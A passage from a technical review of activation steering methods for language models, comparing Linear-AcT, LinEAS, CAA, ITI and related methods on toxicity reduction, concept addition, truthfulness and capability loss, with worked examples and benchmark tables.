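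Linear-AcT applies its edit with a strength $\lambda$ from 0 to 1:

$$a \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,(\omega a + \beta).$$

At a strength of 0 the activation stays as it was, and at 1 it moves all the way to its mapped value. In the example, a value of 3 becomes 1 at full strength and 2 at half strength. Rodríguez and colleagues contrast this with the unbounded strengths of ActAdd, CAA and ITI, but for a mean shift there is no real difference, because with $\omega = 1$ the expression above simplifies to $a + \lambda\beta$, the formula those methods use. The scale is easier to interpret because $\beta$ is defined so that a strength of 1 moves the source average to the target average, though CAA's strength could be defined in the same way.

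The fit is least reliable for extreme values because few examples have them. When removing a behaviour, Linear-AcT therefore edits only values between the lowest and highest in the source set. This matters most if the source set varies less than the target set, because the slope is then likely to be above 1 and would push extreme values further out. The researchers tried nine ranges on Gemma 2 2B, and the full observed range reduced toxicity most among those that raised perplexity by less than one point. Removing the limit raised perplexity more. When adding a concept, they normally edit all values.

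The limit also protects some harmless text. In the example, the observed range is 1 to 3, so among the harmless values, 0 and 0.5 stay the same and only 1 changes. A drawback is that the edit jumps at the boundary. A value of 3 becomes 1, but a value of 3.1 stays at 3.1.

The range comes from averages over the tokens of a sentence, but the edit applies to individual tokens, which vary more. Some token values will therefore fall outside the range, and the averages may poorly estimate the spread the edit has to correct. Averaging still worked better than the alternatives in a test on Gemma 2 2B. At full strength, fitting the map to averages lowered MMLU accuracy from 53.1% to 51.9%. Fitting it to the last token removed slightly more toxicity but lowered accuracy to 48.5%. Accuracy fell to 47.0% with the highest value in each sentence and to 45.9% with the lowest.

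Storing the edit takes little memory. Rodríguez and colleagues edited 52 normalisation layers in Gemma 2 2B, which rescale the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. The slopes and constants for about 120,000 activations take up 0.9 megabytes, and recording the ranges doubles this. At a fixed strength, developers can fold the line into the weights of a preceding linear layer, but only if they drop the range limit, because the limit makes the edit depend on the value it receives.

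#### One layer at a time

An edit to one layer changes the inputs of every later layer, so maps fitted to the original model may be wrong once earlier edits are active. Linear-AcT therefore fits the first layer's map, reruns the sentences through the model with that edit active, fits the second layer's map to the new activations, and so on.

In six comparisons on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, fitting the layers in sequence lowered the toxicity rate by at most 0.09 percentage points compared with fitting them all at once, which is within the variation between runs. It also raised Wikipedia perplexity slightly in all six.

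One possible reason is that, in the published definition, the target sentences also pass through the edits already fitted. Suppose an activation averages 5 on toxic text and 3 on harmless text, and one layer passes it to the next unchanged. The first edit subtracts the gap of 2 from everything, leaving averages of 3 and 1. The gap is still 2, so the second edit subtracts 2 again, and toxic text ends with an average of 1, below the original model's harmless average of 3. Real layers do more than copy their inputs, but the example shows that fitting in sequence doesn't by itself prevent overcorrection.

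### Earlier methods in the same form

Rodríguez and colleagues show that most earlier steering methods also replace an activation $a$ with $\omega a + \beta$ and differ in how they choose $\omega$ and $\beta$. The table shows their scheme applied to the toxic values 1, 2 and 3 and the harmless values 0, 0.5 and 1. Mean-AcT is a simpler version of Linear-AcT that fixes the slope $\omega$ at 1.

| Method | Slope $\omega$ | Constant $\beta$ | 1, 2 and 3 become |
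|---|---|---|---|
| Det-zero | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Expert neurons fixed at their average | 0 | Target average | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| AurA | $1 - 2(\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5)$ | 0 | 0.11, 0.22, 0.33 |
| ActAdd | 1 | Difference between two prompts | −2, −1, 0 (if the prompts give 3 and 0) |
| ITI | 1 | Based on a probe's weights or the difference in means | Depends on the strength |
| CAA and Mean-AcT | 1 | Difference in means | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
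| Linear-AcT | Least squares | Least squares | 0, 0.5, 1 |

For AurA, the toxic value is higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons and equal in one, so the AUROC is 0.94 and the factor is 0.11. The edited values end up much closer together than the harmless ones. ActAdd is the least predictable. If both of its prompts happened to give a value of 1, it would leave the activation unchanged.

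The table doesn't show where in the model each edit applies, which can matter as much as the formula. The covariance map doesn't fit in the table because it mixes activations instead of giving each one its own slope.

### Adding a concept at different strengths

If a strength of 1 means full transport, steering should have its strongest effect near 1 for every concept. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this by steering Gemma 2 2B to write about seven concepts, including football, clouds and churches. For each concept, the target set was 700 sentences containing it and the source set was 700 sentences about other things. They generated 500 sentences at each strength, used Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge whether the concept was present, and measured fluency with Mistral-7B.

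- Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, where the median presence of the concept was 87% and the perplexity of the output was 8.5. At higher strengths, the concept became less common and perplexity rose quickly.
- Mean-AcT peaked at about 2.5.
- ITI reached a similar presence and perplexity to Linear-AcT at a strength of about 5.

In one example, the unsteered model continued "Once upon a time" with a story about an old man collecting mushrooms in a forest. With the football map applied at half strength, the model wrote about a woman who played soccer on Saturday mornings. At full strength, it wrote a short history of the sport.

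Linear-AcT has the advantage here because its best setting is easy to predict. ITI could do about as well, but only after a search for the best strength. That strength varied between tasks in the same paper, from 2 for truthfulness to 8 for toxicity on Gemma 2 2B, partly because the researchers edited different layers. In image generators, Linear-AcT also added styles such as watercolour most strongly at a strength of 1 in both models tested, while ITI's best strength was 2 in one model and 1 in the other.

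There is less evidence that matching the spread improves results. Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT removed toxicity about equally well, so the extra slope made little difference. Rodríguez and colleagues did find that Linear-AcT preserved more variety in the output. On continuations of RTP prompts, Self-BLEU, which measures how much a set of texts repeats the same phrases, was 0.130 without steering, 0.134 with Linear-AcT, 0.140 with Mean-AcT and 0.144 with ITI. The ranking is consistent with their theory, but the differences are small.

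They also plotted the distributions of some activations before and after steering. Linear-AcT brought toxic activations close to the non-toxic distribution, while ITI often moved them too far or not far enough. But they plotted ITI at a strength of 8 and left out Mean-AcT, so the plots can't separate the effect of matching the spread from that of using a well-scaled shift.

### LinEAS: fitting all layers together

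Linear-AcT chooses the best line for each activation without considering what the edit does further on. In their 2025 paper, Rodríguez and colleagues instead trained the lines for all layers at once. They call the method LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering), and later published the paper at the NeurIPS conference as *LinEAS*. It works as follows:

1. Run the original model on the target sentences and record the activations in every chosen layer.
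2. Insert an adjustable slope and constant for each activation in those layers.
3. Run the source sentences through the model with these edits active. For each activation, compare the distribution with the one recorded in step 1, and add up the differences over all layers.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust all the slopes and constants together so that the total becomes smaller. Return to step 3, typically 1,000 times in all.

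The measure of difference is the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, which is the cost of transporting one set of values to the other. For $n$ values in each set, it is

$$W_2^2(a, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}\big)^2.$$

As in Linear-AcT, the lists are sorted, so the sentences don't need to be paired. For the toxic values 1, 2 and 3 and the harmless values 0, 0.5 and 1, the squared gaps are 1, 2.25 and 4, and the distance is their average, 2.42. A mean shift reduces it to 0.17, and the Linear-AcT line reduces it to 0.

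Because the target activations always come from the original model, LinEAS avoids the overcorrection in the two-layer example. Once the first layer has moved the toxic average from 5 to 3, the second layer already matches its target and needs no edit. Joint training can also produce a slightly worse match in one layer if this improves the match in several later ones.

Training the layers jointly made the method less sensitive to where the edits went, but the choice of layer still mattered. When the researchers edited normalisation layers in DeepSeek-7B, ITI and Linear-AcT raised toxicity above its unsteered level, while LinEAS lowered it. When they edited the outputs of attention blocks instead, LinEAS had no consistent lead over Linear-AcT on RTP.

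LinEAS still applies the same line to harmless and toxic text. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues later trained a gate together with the lines so that the steering strength could depend on the text.

### Editing 1% of the activations

LinEAS can also learn which activations to leave alone. The researchers add a penalty to the total distance:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{activations}} W_2^2 \;+\; \gamma R.$$

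$R$ grows as slopes move away from 1 and constants move away from 0, the values that leave an activation unedited, and $\gamma$ sets how much this counts. After each training step, the program moves every slope towards 1 and every constant towards 0 by the same small fixed amount, stopping at those values. If the amount is 0.1, a slope of 1.3 becomes 1.2, while a slope of 1.05 becomes exactly 1. $R$ also contains a term that treats each layer as a group and can remove all the edits in a layer.

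On Qwen-7B, with 32 sentences in each set and 1,000 training steps, Rodríguez and colleagues could cut the share of activations they edited from 100% to about 1% (roughly 1,000 of 100,000) without losing the reduction in toxicity. Wikipedia perplexity fell and MMLU accuracy rose as they made fewer edits, which supports the idea that much of the harm to general capability comes from edits that contribute little to the steering. The pattern was similar with 1,024 sentences, where editing 1% to 5% of the activations was enough.

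This result is from one model. The researchers set $\gamma$ to zero in their main comparison with other methods, so it doesn't show what the penalty would do elsewhere. The penalty also needs tuning, since too large a value leaves so few edits that toxicity hardly changes.

The number of training steps also matters. In the same experiments on Qwen-7B, 100 steps had only a mild effect on toxicity, while 10,000 steps gradually worsened perplexity and MMLU accuracy. Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting. This is plausible because, without the penalty, LinEAS fits about 200,000 parameters to just 64 sentences and can match features of those sentences that are unrelated to toxicity. With 1,024 sentences in each set, training could go on for longer, but 30,000 steps still risked harming the model. Developers therefore need to check general capability during training rather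 than only minimise the loss.

### Combining two edits

A developer might want to steer a model in two ways at once, for example by applying one map after another. This is harder than adding two vectors because the order matters. If one map halves a value and subtracts 0.5 while the other adds 2, a value of 3 becomes 3 in that order and 2 in the reverse order. The second map is also applied to values that the first has changed, and it was not fitted on such values.

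Rodríguez and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with five concepts: day, night, elephant, football and fishing. They fitted a map for each concept with 50 generic sentences as the source and 50 sentences about the concept as the target. They then combined the maps in pairs, generated 200 continuations of "Once upon a time" for each combination and had Qwen-7B-Instruct judge which concepts appeared.

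| | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present with a single map | 82% | 73% | – |
| Either concept present with two maps | 17% | 52% | 39% |
| Both concepts present with two maps | 1.3% | 19% | 17% |

The LinEAS result for single maps was obtained without the sparsity penalty, and the result for both concepts was obtained with it. Without the penalty, both concepts appeared in 16% of the texts, so most of the improvement over Linear-AcT came from joint training. For the prompting baseline, the researchers asked the model to include both concepts.

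Linear-AcT was better at adding one concept but mostly failed at adding two, and its text was often incoherent. For fishing and elephants, only two of its 200 continuations contained both concepts, and neither was coherent. LinEAS combined them in 25, including a story in which a man fishing in a river gives a thirsty elephant a drink. Even so, LinEAS failed to include both concepts about four times out of five, and it did only two percentage points better than a plain request.

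### The time needed to fit each method

With 32 sentences in each set, fitting took 4 seconds for ITI, 16 seconds for Linear-AcT and 564 seconds for LinEAS with 1,000 steps. ITI and Linear-AcT only run the model on the sentences and do simple calculations with the results. LinEAS runs the model and computes gradients through its layers at every step, so it took about 35 times as long as Linear-AcT.

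Nine minutes is trivial for a single edit that a developer will use for months. The time adds up when a developer tries many behaviours, layers, penalties and numbers of steps, and computing gradients takes more memory than running the model. Once fitted, LinEAS applies one slope and one constant to each activation, like Linear-AcT without the range limit, so it is no slower to use.

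## Toxicity removed and capability lost when methods are tested side by side (2024 to 2025)

Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple compared steering methods in two papers, Linear-AcT (2024) and LinEAS (2025). Within each paper, the team tested every method with the same models, prompts and classifier, but the rankings still depend on which layers the team edited, how strong the edits were and how much damage the team allowed. The team was also testing its own methods against other people's, so reruns by other groups are especially useful.

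### Five methods on Gemma and Llama

For the 2024 comparison, Rodríguez and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B continue 1,000 RTP prompts five times for each method. They tried several types of layer and several strengths, and reported the best result for each method. The "LLM judge" column shows how much of the output Llama 3 8B Instruct classified as toxic. Figures after ± are the spread across runs.

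| Model | Method | Strength | Toxic, classifier (%) | Reduced by a factor of | Toxic, LLM judge (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | – | 4.17 ± 0.32 | – | 13.4 | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| | ActAdd | 0.5 | 3.96 ± 0.24 | 1.1 | 13.4 | +0.72 | −0.1 |
| | AurA | – | 2.12 ± 0.27 | 2.0 | 9.0 | +0.21 | −0.1 |
| | ITI | 8 | 0.74 ± 0.18 | 5.6 | 5.4 | +0.92 | −0.5 |
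| | Mean-AcT | 1 | 0.54 ± 0.44 | 7.7 | 4.1 | +0.23 | −1.5 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1 | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 7.5 | 4.1 | +0.81 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | – | 5.80 | – | 15.0 | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| | ActAdd | 0.3 | 5.57 ± 0.45 | 1.0 | 15.7 | +0.65 | +0.2 |
| | AurA | – | 1.90 ± 0.61 | 3.1 | 8.1 | +0.45 | +0.2 |
| | ITI | 3 | 1.60 ± 0.22 | 3.6 | 6.5 | +0.42 | −0.6 |
| | Mean-AcT | 1 | 1.38 ± 0.17 | 4.2 | 5.6 | +0.49 | −0.7 |
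| | Linear-AcT | 1 | 1.35 ± 0.39 | 4.3 | 6.7 | +0.49 | −0.8 |

On Gemma, ActAdd had almost no effect, AurA halved toxicity, and ITI, Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT each removed more than 80% of it. The differences among the last three are within the spread. Mean-AcT's lead over Linear-AcT is 0.02 percentage points, or one text in 5,000. On Llama, the spread is too wide to separate even AurA from the three stronger methods.

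Improvements were smaller in the LLM judge's ratings, where Linear-AcT cut toxicity by a factor of 3.2 on Gemma and 2.2 on Llama, about half the factors measured with the classifier. Part of this gap may come from tuning, because the team picked each strength by its classifier score, which tends to inflate the classifier results. On Llama, Mean-AcT also did clearly better than Linear-AcT in the judge's ratings, and Linear-AcT did no better than ITI.

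Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT lost the most MMLU accuracy on Gemma, at 1.5 and 1.8 points, or about 5% and 6% of the unsteered model's margin over guessing. The 2024 table gives no spread for these scores, but *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses the same test and reports that MMLU accuracy on steered Gemma models varied by about 0.5 points between runs. ITI's half-point loss is therefore hard to distinguish from no loss, but the two larger losses are probably real.

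### Whom the selection rule favours

The table shows the strength that gave the lowest toxicity among those that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1 point. This rule does not limit MMLU losses, so it favors methods that lower MMLU scores. With MMLU losses limited to half a point, ITI's result on Gemma would still have qualified, but Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT would have needed lower strengths and would probably have left more toxicity. The rule also does not limit the perplexity of the steered model's own output, which Linear-AcT raised by 20% on Gemma.

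AurA is at a disadvantage under any such rule because it has no strength setting. It raised perplexity on Gemma by only 0.21 points, but the team could not strengthen it to reduce toxicity further while staying within the allowed increase.

The choice of layers mattered at least as much. On Gemma, Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT did best when they edited the additional normalisation layers after the attention and MLP blocks. When the team edited attention outputs instead, toxicity was 1.06% with Mean-AcT and 0.90% with Linear-AcT, slightly above ITI's 0.74%. On Llama, which lacks these normalisation layers, all three methods edited attention outputs and ended up within 0.25 points of one another. The team also tried ITI on other layers and found it very sensitive to the choice, so the AcT methods have an advantage in working well on normalisation layers, but only on models that have them.

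### Truthfulness at a similar MMLU loss

For TruthfulQA, Rodríguez and colleagues used a better rule to set the strength of each competing method. They chose the strength that gave the highest MC1 accuracy while keeping MMLU no more than about 0.1 points below the best transport map's score. ITI therefore lost about as much MMLU accuracy as Linear-AcT, so their gains in truthfulness can be compared directly.

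| Model | Method | MC1 (%) | MC2 (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 21.05 | 32.80 | 53.10 |
| | ActAdd | 23.01 ± 0.00 | 34.76 ± 0.00 | 52.83 ± 0.00 |
| | AurA | 21.20 ± 0.10 | 32.88 ± 0.22 | 52.73 ± 0.07 |
| | ITI | 24.53 ± 0.11 | 37.06 ± 0.38 | 51.39 ± 0.41 |
| | Mean-AcT | 25.07 ± 0.20 | 38.68 ± 0.30 | 51.81 ± 0.12 |
| | Linear-AcT | 26.00 ± 0.32 | 40.17 ± 0.24 | 51.47 ± 0.27 |
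| Llama 3 8B | None | 25.46 | 40.27 | 65.35 |
| | ActAdd | 26.19 ± 0.00 | 40.88 ± 0.00 | 65.42 ± 0.00 |
| | AurA | 25.34 ± 0.15 | 40.47 ± 0.20 | 65.37 ± 0.06 |
| | ITI | 30.11 ± 0.60 | 45.41 ± 0.24 | 64.71 ± 0.14 |
| | Mean-AcT | 32.88 ± 0.54 | 48.23 ± 0.64 | 64.83 ± 0.14 |
| | Linear-AcT | 33.22 ± 0.22 | 48.69 ± 0.34 | 64.78 ± 0.15 |

The transport maps beat ITI on both models by more than the spread, more clearly on Llama. On Gemma, Linear-AcT also beat Mean-AcT by 0.93 points on MC1, or seven or eight of the benchmark's 817 questions. This was the only result in the 2024 comparison where adjusting the slope as well as the mean made a difference larger than the spread. The two methods were level on Llama.

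The team got its best truthfulness scores with ITI by applying it to the outputs of MLP layers, whereas Li and colleagues shifted selected attention heads, so the result does not directly test the original method. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.7 points on Gemma, while Li and colleagues had seen it rise on LLaMA-7B.

### Four models with 32 sentences per set

The *LinEAS* comparison used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic Jigsaw comments. It added the harder TET prompts and dropped the LLM judge, so every toxicity figure comes from one classifier. It also included three other kinds of baseline:

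- The instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before each prompt.
- ReFT (representation fine-tuning), which trains a small edit to the residual stream.
- Reinforcement learning, which trained a small set of added weights. The reward came from the same classifier that later scored the outputs, a large advantage that the team gave it on purpose.

The first table shows the percentage of toxic continuations on RTP, then on TET.

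| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 / 23.09 | 4.00 / 13.39 | 4.30 / 18.62 | 3.92 / 25.16 |
| One-line prompt | 4.07 / 21.02 | 4.60 / 12.32 | 4.20 / 15.69 | 6.80 / 21.22 |
| CAA, middle layer | 2.86 / 23.33 | 4.93 / 14.04 | 4.72 / 19.07 | 4.00 / 22.32 |
| CAA, every layer | 1.15 / 5.77 | 0.80 / 2.44 | 0.07 / 0.33 | 1.20 / 9.25 |
| ReFT | 2.57 / 18.17 | 2.85 / 11.15 | 2.25 / 10.39 | 3.33 / 20.38 |
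| ITI | 1.87 / 18.16 | 1.17 / 7.15 | 2.83 / 15.18 | 2.97 / 20.68 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.50 / 13.88 | 1.60 / 7.76 | 2.23 / 11.08 | 2.25 / 16.04 |
| LinEAS | 1.07 / 12.70 | 0.73 / 4.02 | 2.30 / 12.09 | 1.88 / 15.39 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.07 / 7.94 | 0.83 / 3.47 | 1.97 / 5.07 | 1.30 / 6.59 |

The second table shows the cost, with Wikipedia perplexity first and MMLU accuracy (%) second.

| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
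|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.67 / 60.95 | 14.79 / 53.03 | 8.49 / 48.31 | 10.67 / 74.26 |
| One-line prompt | 13.65 / 60.96 | 14.81 / 53.18 | 8.51 / 48.23 | 10.65 / 74.23 |
| CAA, middle layer | 13.69 / 60.47 | 14.88 / 51.49 | 8.73 / 44.76 | 10.66 / 73.45 |
| CAA, every layer | 19.30 / 37.67 | 23.52 / 26.86 | Over 1,000 / 23.14 | 12.83 / 48.58 |
| ReFT | 15.58 / 58.84 | 19.93 / 48.99 | 51.58 / 35.56 | 13.80 / 70.43 |
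| ITI | 12.39 / 60.88 | 14.00 / 52.78 | 7.71 / 48.47 | 9.56 / 74.20 |
| Linear-AcT | 13.88 / 60.09 | 14.78 / 52.43 | 8.67 / 47.71 | 10.77 / 73.56 |
| LinEAS | 14.10 / 59.97 | 15.46 / 52.22 | 8.38 / 48.13 | 10.83 / 73.56 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.70 / 60.78 | 15.38 / 52.56 | 8.67 / 47.76 | 10.68 / 74.08 |

On RTP, LinEAS matched reinforcement learning on the two smallest models. The difference was clearer on the TET prompts, where reinforcement learning left 5% to 8% of continuations toxic on every model except Gemma, compared with 12% to 15% for LinEAS. On the two Qwen models, reinforcement learning lost a similar amount of MMLU accuracy or less. Some of its lead in reducing toxicity may come from learning what the classifier fails to flag, but there is no way to tell how much without a second judge.

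The prompt lowered toxicity slightly on TET but raised it on RTP for three of the four models. ReFT removed less toxicity than LinEAS on every model except DeepSeek-7B, and it lowered MMLU accuracy by 2 to 13 points.

#### How far LinEAS is ahead of Linear-AcT

LinEAS had a large lead over Linear-AcT only on Gemma, where it left about half as much toxicity on both sets of prompts. On Qwen-7B, LinEAS's lead on RTP was slightly larger than the two spreads combined (0.19 and 0.13 points). The other differences were within the spread, and Linear-AcT was slightly ahead on DeepSeek-7B.

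The choice of layers may explain part of the result on Gemma. On all four models, the team applied LinEAS to normalisation layers, and Linear-AcT and ITI to attention outputs. But in 2024, Linear-AcT had done better on Gemma's normalisation layers than on its attention outputs. LinEAS also edited twice as many activations on Gemma as the other two methods, because each Gemma layer has two of these normalisation steps and one attention output.

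The tables use the preprint's figures. An automatic online summary of the conference version of *LinEAS* lists the same figures for Gemma but different ones for Qwen-7B. In that summary, Linear-AcT has 21.64% toxicity on TET and 72.18% on MMLU, compared with 14.95% and 73.67% for LinEAS. If these figures are right, LinEAS clearly beats Linear-AcT on Qwen-7B, where the preprint shows a near tie. But an automatic summary is weak evidence, so anyone relying on them should check the conference paper.

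### Difference in means: from no effect to collapse

CAA and Mean-AcT both add the difference in means, and Rodríguez and colleagues treated them as one family in 2024, reporting results only for Mean-AcT. On Gemma, Mean-AcT cut toxicity by a factor of 7.7 and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.5 points. In the 2025 comparison, applying CAA at every layer of the same model lowered MMLU accuracy from 53.0% to 26.9%, close to the score expected from guessing. Applying CAA only at the middle layer lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.5 points and did not reduce toxicity.

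A likely reason for the collapse is that CAA edits the residual stream, where each layer's output includes everything earlier layers have added. If all 26 of Gemma's layers pass on the same gap between toxic and harmless text, CAA subtracts it 26 times, which is a larger version of the overcorrection in the two-layer example for Linear-AcT. Mean-AcT edited the output of each attention and MLP block before it was added to the stream, so each edit corrected only what that block contributed.

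CAA may have failed at one layer because its strength was too low and it had too little data. The team ran it at a strength of 1 with 32 comments per set, and searched for a better setting for ITI but not for CAA. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, fitted a difference in means to 2,000 comments per set and added it at Gemma's middle layer. On toxic RTP prompts, the average toxicity score fell by about 45% at a strength of 1 and by 85% at a strength of 3. The stronger edit raised the perplexity of the output by 33%. Makarov had the model pick the most likely word at each step instead of sampling, so the size of the effect isn't directly comparable between the two studies.

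*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* reports yet another outcome for CAA on Gemma, with 1.20% toxicity and 51.7% on MMLU. These scores nearly match those of Mean-AcT fitted to all layers at once (1.12% and 51.7%). Results labelled "CAA" can therefore come from a useful edit, an ineffective one or a ruined model, depending on where the researchers added the vector.

### ITI's strength and its effect on perplexity

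In the 2024 paper, ITI worked best against toxicity at a strength of 8 on Gemma and 3 on Llama, but in 2025 the team used 0.5 on all four models. Part of the drop comes from choosing one setting for all models instead of the best for each. The smaller example sets may also have changed the direction and length of the vectors. The team also appears to have shifted every attention output, judging by the number of values in ITI's edit, whereas the original method shifts only a few dozen selected heads.

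ITI at a strength of 0.5 changed MMLU accuracy by less than 0.3 points on every model, while Linear-AcT lowered it by 0.6 to 0.9 points. But ITI left more toxicity than Linear-AcT on TET for three of the four models, by more than the spread. With only one point per method, these results cannot show which method has the better trade-off between toxicity and capability. On Gemma, ITI had lower toxicity than Linear-AcT on RTP in 2025, the reverse of the 2024 order, though both gaps are within the spread.

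ITI raised Wikipedia perplexity on both models in 2024, but in 2025 it lowered perplexity by 5% to 10% on all four, so the steered models predicted Wikipedia text better than the originals. This may be because Jigsaw comments come from Wikipedia's discussion pages. An edit towards harmless Jigsaw comments may also push the model towards Wikipedia's subjects and style. At a low strength, this would lower perplexity on Wikipedia text, but at a higher strength the damage from the edit would outweigh the benefit.

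Results from Makarov fit this explanation. Running Mean-AcT, Linear-AcT and a related method at full strength in every layer raised Gemma's perplexity on harmless human-written web text by 24% to 26%. Published increases for such methods on Wikipedia range from 1.5% to 7.2%. Makarov suggests that part of the gap may exist because Wikipedia is similar to the Jigsaw comments, but did not test this. If that is correct, the 1-point limit in the 2024 comparison allowed more damage to ordinary text than it seems to.

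### Reruns by other groups

Other researchers have repeated parts of the 2024 comparison, usually as a baseline for a method of their own. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* used the same two models and the same test, with ten runs instead of five. Its toxicity figures for ActAdd, AurA and ITI are identical to the 2024 ones, so the researchers probably copied them. The figures for the two transport maps are new:

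| Toxic, classifier (%) | Gemma 2 2B, 2024 paper | Gemma 2 2B, rerun | Llama 3 8B, 2024 paper | Llama 3 8B, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-AcT | 0.54 ± 0.44 | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 1.38 ± 0.17 | 1.21 ± 0.41 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 1.00 ± 0.27 | 1.35 ± 0.39 | 1.68 ± 0.48 |

In the rerun, both maps again removed most of the toxicity. The affine map showed no advantage over the plain mean shift, Mean-AcT, which left less toxicity on both models. The LLM judge's scores showed the same pattern. MMLU scores were about the same.

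The paper's own method, PID-AcT, borrows from the controllers that keep industrial machines at a set temperature or speed. The vector it adds at layer $k$ is

$$u_k = K_p\, r_k + K_i \sum_{j<k} r_j + K_d\,(r_k - r_{k-1}),$$

where $r_k$ is the difference in means that remains at layer $k$ after the earlier edits, and the three constants set the weight of each term. With only the first term, this is Mean-AcT. The second term adds up the gaps from earlier layers to remove any difference that persists, and the third responds to changes in the gap to prevent overshooting. PID-AcT lowered toxicity to 0.51% on Gemma and 0.72% on Llama, but its lead over Mean-AcT is within the spread on both. It also raised Gemma's Wikipedia perplexity by 1.24 points, which would have disqualified that setting under the 2024 rule.

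*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) introduced CHaRS, which sorts toxic and harmless activations into clusters and gives each toxic cluster its own shift. The paper reports up to 43% less toxicity than Linear-AcT, with the largest gains on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On Gemma, toxicity was 0.53% with CHaRS and 0.67% with Linear-AcT, and the spreads of the two results overlapped.

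Makarov compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT, the simpler baseline, using the original CHaRS code on Gemma and on Granite-3.1-2B, a small IBM model. The two methods were statistically equivalent in all eight tests, with margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. Linear-AcT's results were also very similar. Makarov did not test the two larger models, so the bigger gains reported for them remain unchecked.

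The similarity has a mathematical explanation. The average of CHaRS's cluster shifts, weighted by cluster size, equals the difference in means no matter how the clusters are paired. Suppose the toxic activations are split evenly between 2 and 6, and the harmless ones between 1 and 3. Moving 2 to 1 and 6 to 3 gives shifts of −1 and −3. Moving 2 to 3 and 6 to 1 gives +1 and −5. Both pairs average −2. At the settings in the released code, CHaRS weights the shifts nearly in proportion to cluster size for every token, so each token receives nearly the plain mean shift.

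Skifstad and colleagues also found that Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT nearly tied on truthfulness. The combined score for truth and informativeness was 44.9 with Mean-AcT and 44.3 with Linear-AcT on Llama-3.2-1B, 50.1 with both on Gemma-2-2B, and 51.7 and 51.4 on Qwen-2.5-3B. On two other models, the scores differed by about two points, with each method ahead on one. Linear-AcT's small lead on Gemma in the 2024 multiple-choice test therefore did not appear in written answers.

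### The same comparison at several strengths and with several judges

Makarov also built a version of CHaRS that sends each token mainly along the shifts of its nearest clusters, and compared it with a single mean shift at several strengths. At a strength of 1, the difference in toxicity was not significant. At 3, the clustered version left 39% less toxicity than the single shift on Gemma and 61% less on Granite.

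Which method produced more fluent text depended on how their strengths were matched. On Granite, with both at a strength of 3, the clustered version's output had 17% higher perplexity than the mean shift's, but the clustered version also removed more toxicity. The mean shift needed a strength of about 4.4 to match that toxicity, and the clustered version's perplexity was then 12.5% lower. This doesn't prove that the gain comes from treating tokens differently, since a nearly constant vector built from the same clusters also reduced toxicity more than the mean shift did.

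The choice of classifier also changed the size of the advantage. Makarov points out that most classifiers used on RTP were trained on Jigsaw comments. The steering edits come from the same collection, so an edit may remove exactly what the classifier detects. On Gemma at a strength of 3, the advantage was 39% with such a classifier. It fell to 21%, which was not statistically significant, with a classifier trained to detect implicit hate speech, and to 9% with one trained on offensive tweets.

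## How the choice of examples affects the result (2024 to 2026)

Unpaired examples are easier to collect than pairs, but they give a less precise estimate of how wanted and unwanted text differ, a problem that more data fixes. Any other difference between the two sets also ends up in the edit, even with more data.

### How precise an average is with and without pairs

A steering vector made from a few dozen sentences is an estimate of the vector that unlimited data would give. Consider a single activation with standard deviations $\sigma_a$ in the source set and $\sigma_b$ in the target set. With $n$ matched pairs, the estimated difference in means has the variance

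$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between partners. With separately collected sets of $n_a$ and $n_b$ examples, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{n_a} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n_b}.$$

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate. If both standard deviations are 1, the correlation is 0.8 and each set has 32 examples, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.4/32} \approx 0.11$ with pairs and $\sqrt{2/32} = 0.25$ without them. Unpaired sets would need 160 examples each, five times as many, to give an equally precise estimate.

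Activations for the two texts in a pair are correlated because the texts share content. If an activation is high for sentences about meetings, it is high for both the rude and the polite version of such a sentence, and subtraction removes this shared effect. Shuffling the pairs leaves the steering vector unchanged because the set contains the same texts, so the gain in precision comes from collecting matched texts rather than from the order in which they are subtracted.

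When unpaired sets differ in size, the smaller one limits how precisely the difference between their means can be estimated. If both sets have unit variance, 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments give a standard error of 0.050. An unlimited supply of non-toxic comments would lower it only to 0.045.

These errors add up across activations. Suppose the residual stream has 1,600 numbers with independent errors, and the true difference in means is a vector of length 10. With 32 unpaired examples per set, the errors are each about 0.25 in size and have a combined length of about $0.25 \times \sqrt{1600} = 10$, so the model receives the intended edit plus a random one of the same size. With 32 pairs, the random part has a length of about 4.5. In the unpaired case, the noise also increases the vector's length from 10 to about 14.

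### Results with more and fewer examples

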